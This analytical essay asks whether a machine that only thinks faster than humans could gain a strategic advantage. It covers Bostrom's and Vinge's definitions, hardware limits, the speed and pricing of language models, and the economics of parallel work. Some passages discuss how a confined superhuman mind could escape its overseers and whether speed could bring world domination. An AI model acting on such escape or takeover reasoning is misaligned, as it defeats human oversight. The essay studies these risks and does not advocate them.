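# Speed superintelligence: whether thinking faster, without thinking better, would give a machine a strategic advantage

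## The three kinds of superintelligence and the question about speed

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a mind, usually a hypothetical machine, that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word into wide use and distinguishes systems that think faster, systems that pool a great many lesser minds, and systems that think better. Bostrom finds the first kind, speed superintelligence, conceptually easiest to analyze. Such a system could do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Its thoughts would all be within human reach, so writers disagree on whether having them sooner would be enough to get the better of companies and governments, which might match it with more staff and quicker tools.

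### Bostrom's three kinds

Bostrom uses "much faster" to mean something like several orders of magnitude, so at least a factor of a hundred. He says in a note that a system that could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka would still qualify, because he is interested in abilities with economic or strategic weight. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage in which Bostrom estimates what such an emulation could do. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

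The speed-up factor, written *s*, is the number of times faster than a human a system does the same mental work. Subjective time, the thinking time that the fast mind has, is calendar time multiplied by *s*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on machine superintelligence, counted the labour of machine researchers in "subjective years" in a 1996 essay that Goertzel (2015) quotes at length in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's figures are mostly accurate. Eight hours at *s* = 1,000,000 come to eight million hours, or about 913 years without sleep. Four hours at *s* = 10,000 come to 40,000 hours, some twenty years of full-time work, which is more than enough for a thesis. His best-known illustration is less accurate. In it, a friend drops a teacup and an observer at *s* = 10,000 watches it sink toward the carpet for several hours. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, so the observer would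 have about an hour and a quarter.

Subjective time measures only how long a mind has been thinking. Bostrom concedes that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut if it worked for thousands of subjective years, and that a mind with a fixed memory would eventually have to forget one thing for every new thing it learned.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organization. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein is born once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Firms and countries are already collective intelligences, but by Bostrom's definition they fall far short of superintelligence, and even a world population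 50% larger would not reach the threshold. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), excluded companies and the scientific community from the term altogether.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better, so it can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of them has produced anything like human science. Bostrom attributes the difference to specific features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Bostrom had leaned toward this kind of advantage before the book. In 2009, answering the annual question that the online forum Edge puts to scientists and writers, he named faster processing as the most obvious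 strength of machines, but added that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more.

Which kind of superintelligence does best at a job depends on whether the job's steps can be done at the same time. In serial work, each step depends on the last, as in a long calculation where every line uses the result of the line above. Parallel work can be divided among many people, as in proofreading a thousand unrelated letters. A thousand people could proofread the letters in the time one person needs for a single letter, but they would finish the calculation no faster than one person could. Other things being equal, Bostrom says, speed superintelligence excels at long sequences of steps, while collective superintelligence excels at tasks that can be divided and at tasks that need many different perspectives and skills.

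### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do once it has built other tools or minds. He holds that the three kinds of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could, over time, develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind, for example, could design one that thinks better.

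Saying that the three kinds have equal indirect reach is a weak claim, as Bostrom half admits, because present-day humanity has the same reach, provided that we eventually build a superintelligence of some kind. The difference, he says, is that any of the three could create the others faster than we could create any of them from where we now stand. Indirect reach therefore matters to a contest only if a superintelligence can build the other kinds quickly enough, and that depends on facts about research that the definitions do not contain.

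Bostrom is more cautious about direct reach. He thinks there may be no definite ordering, since so much depends on how fast a speed superintelligence is and how clever a quality superintelligence is. He suggests that "in some vague sense" quality superintelligence would be the most capable, because it could solve problems that the other two kinds, for all practical purposes, could not.

Speed can in principle substitute for quality, but the speed-up required may be absurdly large, and nobody has a general way to calculate it. The formal argument that the kinds do not differ at all relies on the Turing machine, an idealized computer that carries out one simple step at a time. By the Church–Turing thesis, it can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can compute, and a person with unlimited scrap paper and time could follow its steps by hand. A participant in the online thread *Bostrom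 flies by an issue that's very important* therefore asked whether a quality superintelligence would be anything more than a radically faster one. Bostrom had already answered in his notes that finite memory and reasonable time limit what a mind can do in practice. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to work through the steps of a Turing machine but would presumably never arrive at general relativity alone.

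Speed can also be hard to distinguish from quality, as Bostrom says of AI systems that do not imitate the brain. A chess program on faster hardware can search further ahead in the same time, so it plays stronger moves although only its speed has changed. "No better judgment" therefore has to mean no better than a human being's *given the same subjective time*. A fast mind will often look wiser than it is when judged by calendar time. At *s* = 10,000, it can put about a week of thought into an answer that arrives within a minute.

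### Weak and strong superhumanity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made much the same distinction two decades before Bostrom's book. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, reached it while discussing a proposal by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out over some years of their own time. At that speed, a subjective year lasts about 32 seconds outside, and a decade a little over five minutes.

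Vinge called this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity". (Bostrom, citing him, gives the phrase as "weak superintelligence".) "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human-equivalent mind. Vinge found it hard to say exactly how, but he thought the difference was profound, and he used the example of a dog's mind to explain why he doubted that any amount of extra speed would close the gap. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence rested on the weak model, and he wanted guesses about the distant future to start from the strong one. He thought the weak kind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million-fold speed-up would be tens of thousands of years for the machine.

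Vinge, who first put the matter in these terms, thought that speed was enough to break out of a locked house but too little to explain what would come after. These views are consistent because the prisoner has an unusually easy opponent. The masters have fixed the locks in advance and do nothing during the five minutes in which the prisoner spends a decade planning, and the prisoner needs to find only one hole. A machine trying to prevail over a government would have to succeed repeatedly against many people, some of whom would notice its early moves and respond. Vinge's story is good evidence that confinement is harder than it looks, but it has little bearing on whether a fast mind could rule anybody.

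### Are these kinds at all?

Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested in *Superintelligence 5* (2014) that the chapter is about ways of being better, and that "forms" is a misleading word for them. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, without becoming a different kind of baker. She thought pooling minds was a way to become faster or do better things, and hardly a separate kind of improvement. Real differences of form, such as the one between an emulation and an AI, are independent of this classification. Grace's reading suits the question about speed rather well, because one can hold the quality of a mind's thinking fixed, increase its speed and see what changes, without supposing that anyone will build a machine that improves only in speed.

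The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They reject what they call the linear model, which places every mind on one scale from less to more intelligent. They attribute it to Bostrom, who describes machines that start far below the human baseline, reach it, and then pass the combined ability of humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments and no principled way to weigh them against one another, so two scoring models that are about equally plausible could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make.

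Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies most strongly to quality superintelligence, since "far better at thinking" requires a scale for measuring thinking. Speed superintelligence requires only comparing how long a machine and a human take. The comparison is exact for an emulation, which does the same work as a human in less time. An AI with uneven abilities has a different speed-up factor for each task, enormous for arithmetic and meaningless for a task it cannot do. If they are right about what AI will be like, and their reasons are good, then a human-like mind that is uniformly faster is an idealization that isolates the effect of speed but poorly predicts any particular machine.

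In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the pseudonymous critic Fods12 had made a related criticism of Bostrom. Fods12 argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: (1) the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, (2) a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and (3) skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Bostrom's argument that a machine could improve itself exponentially needs the second sense, because exponential growth requires a quantity that can grow. His argument that the machine would acquire every strategically useful skill needs the first. Fods12 sees no single sense that makes all of Bostrom's conclusions plausible at once.

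A commenter answered that the single quantity is a red herring, since a system could make progress on several variables at once. Goertzel credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a similar defence, that intelligence may be a confusing grab bag of abilities so long as some of the important ones keep rising as technology improves. That seems a fair reply, though it leaves open which abilities keep rising. Fods12's objection doesn't affect the definition of speed superintelligence, which uses only the full-range sense, but it does apply to the further step from a fast mind to a self-improving one, because an equation for that growth needs a single quantity.

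### Faster than whom?

The claim that a machine thinks no better than a human depends on which human is meant. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, uses "a typical human mind" as the standard. Bostrom writes of "a human intellect", and his mazurka note refers to everything that any human could do. That standard is far more demanding, because one system would need the skills of physicists, diplomats and programmers. The choice affects whether a fast mind counts as superintelligent, since Bostrom's general definition refers to the best current human minds. A person of middling talent might, after some subjective centuries, know more law than any lawyer alive and still produce no mathematics worth publishing.

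The phrase "speed superintelligence" could describe at least three different rivals. At a speedup of *s* = 1,000, one calendar year holds a thousand subjective years. One such rival, a sped-up average person, could read everything relevant to a dispute, write and revise drafts, and check every figure repeatedly. It would be formidable wherever diligence decides the outcome, but opponents with better judgment might still see what it had missed.

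A sped-up version of a top expert, such as one of the world's best litigators, would bring expert judgment, but only in one field. A large company would oppose it with litigators, accountants and engineers. The sped-up expert would have time to learn the other professions but might lack the talent for them.

The hardest opponent is an organization that combines speed with numbers, such as a thousand people with varied skills, each thinking a thousand times faster than normal. An ordinary firm of the same size and talent would differ from it only in speed, so the firm couldn't compensate with better judgment or wider expertise. A single digital mind might come close to this easily because, as Bostrom points out, software is quick to copy. But the copies would share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies of one lawyer would lack the range of a law firm with a thousand different people.

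Writers on speed superintelligence do not always imagine the same rival. Vinge's prisoner is the reader, an intelligent person of no specified talent, while Bostrom's emulation writes doctoral theses. Conclusions about one do not carry over to the other, and neither is a fast organization.

### What speed would have to win

The largest advantage discussed in this literature is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. A trading firm that beats every competitor for a decade has a strategic advantage but nothing close to a decisive one. To judge how long a lead might last, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the great powers raced in the twentieth century. The gap between the leader and the nearest follower ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space,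 to about sixty. For the fission bomb it was 49 months. At *s* = 10,000, a one-month lead is more than eight hundred years of thought. This comparison overstates the benefit of speed, because much of the time in those races went into building reactors and rockets, and faster thinking would not have sped up the physical construction.

One claim is that speed alone would be enough for a strategic advantage. On this view, rivals are limited mainly by thinking time, and a mind with centuries of it could produce plans, money, software or a better mind before they could respond. The main support for this claim comes from Bostrom's book. He holds that the three kinds of superintelligence are equivalent in a practically relevant sense, and that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Together these imply that a fast mind with human judgment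 could dominate the world. But the equivalence he defends is in indirect reach, so the fast mind may win by first building something else. He is less confident about the direct reach of merely human-like minds. He thinks it conceivable that a collective superintelligence made up of a great many of them would have overwhelming economic productivity but lack a matching ability to strategize.

The opposite claim is that speed alone is easy to match. Wilks (2019), a pioneer of language processing by computer, argued that raw speed "can always be ramped up with enough parallelism", so it is hard to relate speed itself to any advance in intelligence. He was discussing pattern recognition and the retrieval of stored information, which divide well among processors. Serial work does not, and his remark gives no reason to think that rivals could catch up there by buying more machines. The reading group's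 next instalment, *Superintelligence 6*, reports a different argument from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that speeding up human thought cannot speed up progress very much because progress will soon run into slower processes. If Kelly is right, a fast mind has little advantage, whereas if Wilks is right, the advantage may be real until the other side buys more machines.

Both claims could be false. A fast mind might beat any single firm to a patent or a contract, year after year, and still never come close to world domination. Speed would then not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but the firms that kept losing would find it hard to match.

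## How much faster a machine can think, and what the speed costs

Bostrom's case for very fast minds starts from hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at some two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. The quickest nerve fibres carry impulses at around 120 metres a second, and light, which sets the limit for signals between chips, is more than two million times faster than that. These ratios compare components, so they don't measure how much faster a machine could think. A neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch, so the machine's speed of thought depends on how many electronic steps must happen one after another to do what a neuron does in one.

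### Steps in a row

Suppose that reproducing one neuron firing takes a million transistor operations. If the operations can run in parallel, a million transistors can do them all at once, and the machine stays ten million times faster than the neuron. If they must run one after another, it is only ten times faster. The speed-up factor is about 10,000,000/*d*, where *d* is the serial depth of the work, the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence.

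Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a value for *d* in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a few hundred transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change state 1,000 times in series whenever it fires. This would be necessary if, for example, the strength of the pulse changed 999 times along its route and each change depended on the last. Even then, a digital brain could think 10,000 times faster than a biological one. They regard the assumption as generous, not as a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would need. It covers only the passing on of a pulse. They know of no agreed figure for computing whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if the depth were much more than a thousand, since biology tends to compute in parallel.

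People recognize a familiar face in less than half a second, which leaves time for at most a hundred neuron firings in a row, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel. The number of sequential steps inside a single neuron is less certain. If it were 100,000, the speed-up factor would be 100, the bottom of the range Bostrom has in mind.

The estimate also assumes circuits wired for this one job, with every value already beside the transistor that uses it. Existing computers spend much of their time fetching values from memory and passing them between chips. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a reasonable guess at what physics permits, but not at what anyone can build soon.

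### The world at ten thousand and a million times human speed

At *s* = 10,000, one second outside lasts two hours and 47 minutes for the fast mind. A human reaction time of a quarter of a second lasts about 42 minutes, a sentence that takes five seconds to say lasts nearly fourteen hours, and an email reply that comes in ten minutes takes 69 days. In the rest of Bostrom's teacup scene, which Milan quotes, the observer watches the friend's body slowly show dismay as the signal travels along his nerves, and has time to order a replacement cup.

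At *s* = 1,000,000, the cup takes five subjective days to reach the carpet, the five-second sentence lasts 58 days, and the ten-minute email takes 19 years. Bostrom infers that such a mind would prefer to deal with digital objects and other fast minds, and might handle matter through very small tools, because small limbs can move faster than large ones.

Messages between distant places also seem slow to a fast mind. Light takes 0.067 seconds to travel the roughly 20,000 kilometres along the surface to the far side of the Earth. A mind at *s* = 10,000 would experience that delay as about 11 minutes, and one at a million as 18.5 hours, with an equal wait for the reply. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, which makes the one-way delays 17 minutes and 28 hours. Bostrom points out that light is roughly a million times faster than a jet, so a mind sped up a million times would find a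 long-distance call as slow as we find the flight. He expects fast minds that work together to move into the same building.

The same delay limits how large a single fast mind can be. A signal takes roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. For the parts of a machine at *s* = 10,000 to communicate as quickly relative to its thinking speed, a signal must cross the machine in one microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. At a million times human speed, the limit is three metres. A machine spread over several continents could still hold many fast minds, but each would wait minutes or days of its own time to hear from the others, so they would work more like a group of people exchanging letters than like one mind. A single fast mind is therefore confined to one site, which is a weakness if an opponent can find it and cut the power.

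### How fast the systems on sale are

Language models, the AI systems that come closest to doing general human work, write one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Because these models do much of their reasoning in writing, their output speed is a rough measure of how fast they think. For comparison, adults read silently at about 240 words a minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 50.

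OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote 71 tokens a second at its highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*. In another Artificial Analysis measurement, the same model wrote 54. OpenAI also sells a faster service at a higher price. The median speed of that service is 84 tokens a second, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a listing by Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to AI providers.

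Specialized chips can run AI models much faster than graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that uses hardware from the chip maker Cerebras to run an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Artificial Analysis verified that figure, which was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU-based cloud provider.

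Smaller models run faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) promised more than 1,000 tokens a second from a cut-down programming model, and within weeks an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2026) put the speed at over 1,200. The extreme case is 17,000 tokens a second, for a small, heavily compressed model that the company Taalas built into a custom chip. That figure comes from an anonymous website, AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026), and deserves less trust than the others.

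| System | Tokens per second | Times reading speed | Times speaking speed | Times typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 71 | 13 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 16 | 25 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (claimed maximum) | 750 | 140 | 225 | 675 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 180 | 290 | 880 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 225 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Small Llama model on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 3,200 | 5,100 | 15,300 |

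These multiples do not strictly measure how much faster a machine thinks. A person thinks while typing, and a machine may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. If it writes ten times as many, its advantage is a tenth of what the table suggests. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that OpenAI's figures are maximum speeds, that their method is unpublished, and that output speed leaves out the time a system spends reading its input and waiting for other software.

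The time to finish a whole task is a better measure. Cerebras (2026) compared the Ultrafast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of legal, financial and engineering assignments, matched for quality, and the fast version finished 5.6 times sooner. It finished 6.9 times sooner on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge where nearly all the time goes into generating text. Cerebras sells the chips, so it has reason to choose flattering tasks, yet both gains were less than half the advertised 14-fold speedup. If the model did write 14 times faster throughout, the first result implies that about 11% of the original time was spent on things that faster writing could not shorten.

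All of these systems are far from the limits of their components. At 71 tokens a second, one token takes 14 milliseconds, enough time for a two-gigahertz processor to complete 28 million cycles.

### Why faster answers mean fewer of them

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains what takes up the time when a language model runs. He builds a mathematical model of the cost of running one at different speeds on Nvidia's H100 chip. Newer chips are faster, but the mechanism is the same.

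A language model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters, and in the simplest designs the chip must read all of them from memory to produce one token. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading them all once would take 42 milliseconds if the model fitted on one chip, which it doesn't. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so a chip that serves one customer spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

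Providers get round this by batching, which means reading the parameters once and using them for many customers' requests together. In Erdil's formula, the ideal number of requests is the one at which arithmetic takes as long as reading:

*b* = *p* × *C* / (2 × *B*)

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* the chip's arithmetic operations per second and *B* the bytes it reads per second. For the H100 this comes to about 300. Each customer still gets 24 tokens a second, but the chip now produces about 7,000 in total instead of 24. Adding still more requests slows everyone down without making a token any cheaper.

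To give each customer a faster answer, the provider has to divide the model among several chips, so that each reads only a part. But the chips must then combine their partial results after every major calculation, four times in each of the model's layers. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so one token requires 320 exchanges in a row. These exchanges are the serial depth that matters in practice, and each takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil's simple version of the token time, in seconds, is

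*T* = *L* × 4 × 0.000002 × (√*N* − 1) + *p* × *P* / (*N* × *B*)

for *N* chips, *L* layers and *P* parameters. The second term, reading, shrinks as *N* grows. The first, communication, keeps growing. Eight chips give about 155 tokens a second, 26 chips give 234, and 100 chips give only about 160. Beyond 26, extra hardware makes the answer slower, even for a customer who doesn't care about cost. Erdil assumes about one microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips. Light would travel 300 metres in that time, so most of the delay comes from the electronics, and engineers can still reduce it. If the exchanges took no time at all, a provider could in principle quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token, without end.

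In this simple model, the top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting. Erdil says this is too optimistic because it ignores the data that the chips exchange. The volume of that data grows with the number of requests in the batch, so a provider who wants speed must also shrink the batch, and fewer customers then share each reading of the parameters. In his full model, an economical arrangement for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger language model, uses 8 chips to serve 58 requests at 61 tokens a second each. The fastest arrangement uses 48 chips to serve one request at 122 tokens a second. This doubles the customer's speed but cuts the output per chip from about 440 tokens a second to 2.5. Few providers would go that far, but any move in that direction gives up total output for speed.

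Long trains of thought raise the cost of each new token, because to add one a model must consult a stored record of everything it has read and written so far. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, this record reaches 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens, and reading it then costs at least $6 per million new tokens at the rental prices he uses. A system writing 750 tokens a second would produce 100,000 in a little over two minutes. Other designs shrink the record. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, it is about a sixth of the size.

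Some techniques increase speed at a lower cost. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. A rule for rejecting drafts guarantees that the final text has the same probabilities as the large model's own. Erdil finds that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per token rises by about 12%. Hardware improves more slowly. In his comparison of three generations of Nvidia chips, each new generation raised speed by about 25% at the same cost per token.

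Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. Developers have made models more capable partly by making them larger, so they may have to choose between speed and capability.

Cerebras addresses the memory problem by making each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 processing cores. The chip reads memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is too big for one wafer, each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The 6,000-fold increase in reading speed brought at most a 14-fold increase in output speed. Erdil observed a similar pattern with Groq, another maker of specialized chips. Groq's chips read memory about 24 times faster than an H100, but its service was two to three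 times faster than the best one on Nvidia hardware.

### What buyers pay, and how many copies they give up

In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, set fast mode at twice the standard rate and Ultrafast mode normally at six times. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $50 at standard speed, $100 in fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast mode. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the prices were $40, $80 and an introductory $120, which was due to double on 1 March 2027.

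The same money buys less output in a faster mode, in proportion to the higher price per token. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives a speed gain of up to 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, at twice the price per token. At that speed, one copy writing continuously costs as much as five standard copies, which together write twice as much. If Ultrafast gives later models the same 14-fold gain at six times the price, one copy costs as much as 84 standard copies, which together write six times as much. The fast copy is still cheap by human standards. At 750 tokens a second and the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol in Ultrafast mode, an hour of continuous writing costs $162, before charges for what the model reads.

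Prices do not follow hardware costs exactly. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*, shows that by Opus 4.8 the fast price had fallen from $150 to $50 per million output tokens, compared with a standard price of $25. Finout's *Claude Opus 5 pricing 2026* (2026) lists the same prices for Opus 5, again for 2.5 times the speed. In under six months, the price of the same speed increase fell from six times the standard rate to twice the standard rate. A rival that can't afford speed now may be able to buy it from the same supplier within the year.

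Customers seem to value speed highly. To match his model to the prices and speeds on the market in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. He inferred this from a handful of providers, and it is weak evidence about speeds far beyond those on sale then.

### The fiftyfold researcher

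Forecasts about automated research often put machines at about 50 times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland use that figure in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares imaginary companies. Their AI company runs 200,000 copies of a system that matches the best human researcher but works 50 times faster. The numbers come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote, though Greenblatt's own estimates are similar.

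Greenblatt explains in a footnote that the 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which corresponds to a human who works eight hours a day, seven days a week. Against a 40-hour week, the factor would be 4.2. Dividing 50 by three leaves about 17, some of which comes from better coordination, including sharing information with weaker models, which lets the system finish some tasks sooner. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much. If coordination were worth a factor of 1.5, the machine would think only about 11 times faster than a person during working hours.

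Seventeen times human speaking speed is about 56 tokens a second, which standard services already reach, so the fiftyfold figure does not require unusually fast hardware. It is harder to meet the assumption that a system can match the best researchers without writing far more than they would need to think through the same problem. Greenblatt concedes that the first systems this good may need so much computing per answer that fewer can run and each is slower, and his scenario is set after costs have had time to fall. Human firms can also get part of the factor of three by working in shifts, though they lose time at every handover.

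In the scenario, one researcher at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s, and one at human speed needs a fifth of an H100. The firm has ten million H100s and uses a fifth of them to run researchers, enough for either 200,000 fast copies or ten million at human speed. Greenblatt notes that this leaves out the computing saved by running the system slowly, and Erdil's work suggests that the savings could be large. If a fast copy used three times as much computing per thought as a slow one, which is the penalty for top speed in Erdil's simplest model, the same chips could run thirty million researchers at human speed.

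## One fast worker against many slow ones

Thirty million slow researchers would do three times as much thinking in total as Greenblatt and Lifland's 200,000 fast ones, but they would get more done only if the work divided well. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gave three reasons why adding minds is a worse way to gain ability than speeding one up. A group needs a task that splits into parts, must spend effort communicating, and cannot finish any single part as quickly as a comparable fast mind can. In her example, someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately have the answer when the luckiest of them finds it, usually only a little sooner than one person would.

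### What a fast worker can copy from a group

Grace concluded that a comparable fast mind could do anything a group can do, at least as well. Suppose that a hundred people work for an hour, sharing their results at the end of each minute, while one person with all their knowledge thinks a hundred times faster. During any given minute, the members of the group can use only what their colleagues had found before it began. The fast worker can therefore do each member's work in turn and finish all of it within that minute. After an hour, the fast worker has everything the group has, without having spent time explaining it to anyone. The group cannot copy the fast worker this way, because when each step depends on the one before, only one member can work at a time.

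Let *W* be the hours a project would take one ordinary person, and *D* the hours in its longest chain of dependent steps. However well *N* people organize themselves, they need at least *W*/*N* hours and at least *D* hours. One worker at *N* times the speed needs only *W*/*N*. If a project would take one ordinary person 1,000 hours and its longest chain takes 50, a hundred people need at least 50 hours, and so do a thousand, while one person working a hundred times faster needs 10.

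It is often hard to tell how long the chain really is. Adding a thousand numbers looks like a thousand steps in a row, but helpers can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. For other calculations, nobody has found such a shortcut. The standard example is working out the output of an electronic circuit in which each gate needs the results of earlier gates. Computer scientists call this problem and others like it P-complete, and an ordinary computer can solve them in a reasonable time. If a parallel machine with a reasonable number of processors could solve even one of them in a number of rounds that grew only about as fast as the number of digits in the problem's size, parallel machines could do the same for every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.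 The theory covers the worst cases of very large problems, so extra processors may still help somewhat, and it doesn't settle whether planning a lawsuit or a research programme is more like adding numbers or tracing a circuit.

The argument for the fast worker also assumes that one mind can hold everything the group knows and switch among a hundred trains of thought without losing track of any of them. Grace acknowledged that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, so they can do much more productive thinking than one person. But she argued that this isn't an advantage of groups as such, because a single fast system could take different approaches at different times.

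Her reply works better for differences in approach than for differences in talent. Suppose the quality of people's ideas about some problem averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and half the variance comes from lasting differences between people and half from luck. The best of a hundred ideas from a hundred different people will average about 150, and the best of a hundred ideas from one average person about 135. The second figure is lower because one person's ideas vary only by luck, while different people's ideas also vary by talent.

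Human groups benefit from diversity more than copies of one AI model do, because the copies share their blind spots. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. Trammell also expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Until then, diversity helps a human firm that faces a fast machine but does little for a thousand slow copies of that machine.

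### How much each added worker contributes

Economists often summarize the difficulty of dividing work with a parallelization exponent, λ. If one worker produces 1 unit, *N* workers produce *N* to the power λ. A hundred people produce a hundred times as much as one person when λ is 1, and no more than one person when λ is 0. A single worker at *N* times the speed produces *N* units, provided that nothing external causes a delay. For *N* = 100 and λ = 0.4, the group produces about 6 units and the fast worker produces 100.

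By the same formula, a group needs *s* to the power 1/λ members to match one worker sped up by a factor of *s*, and this number becomes very large when λ is small.

| λ | Output of 100 workers | Workers needed to match one at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 10 billion |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 100,000 |
| 0.55 | 13 | 4,300 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 720 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

People who forecast automated AI research have used or defended every value in the table below 1, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. One forecaster who used 0.4 called it about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and believed that it came from studies of software engineering. The exponent also means different things in different models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the rate at which AI algorithms improve is

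θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is the present quality of the algorithms, φ reflects whether ideas get easier or harder to find as the algorithms improve, θ is a scaling factor, and *F* combines researchers with the computing power they use. An exponent fitted to a combination of people and computers is not a measure of how well people alone can divide their thinking.

A single exponent probably underestimates the output of small groups. With λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill would produce only as much as one of them working 16 times faster, which is hard to believe of any competent laboratory. The same exponent implies that a thousand researchers produce 2.5 times as much as a hundred, which is easier to believe. Low estimates of λ make most sense when a large organization hires more people. The comparison of 6 with 100 therefore probably exaggerates a fast worker's lead over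 a well-run team of a hundred.

For very large groups the formula is too optimistic, because it implies that enough people could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a project to double a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers could not do this in ten minutes, however many joined the project, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them is also research. If he is right, in some projects no number of slow workers could match a sufficiently fast one.

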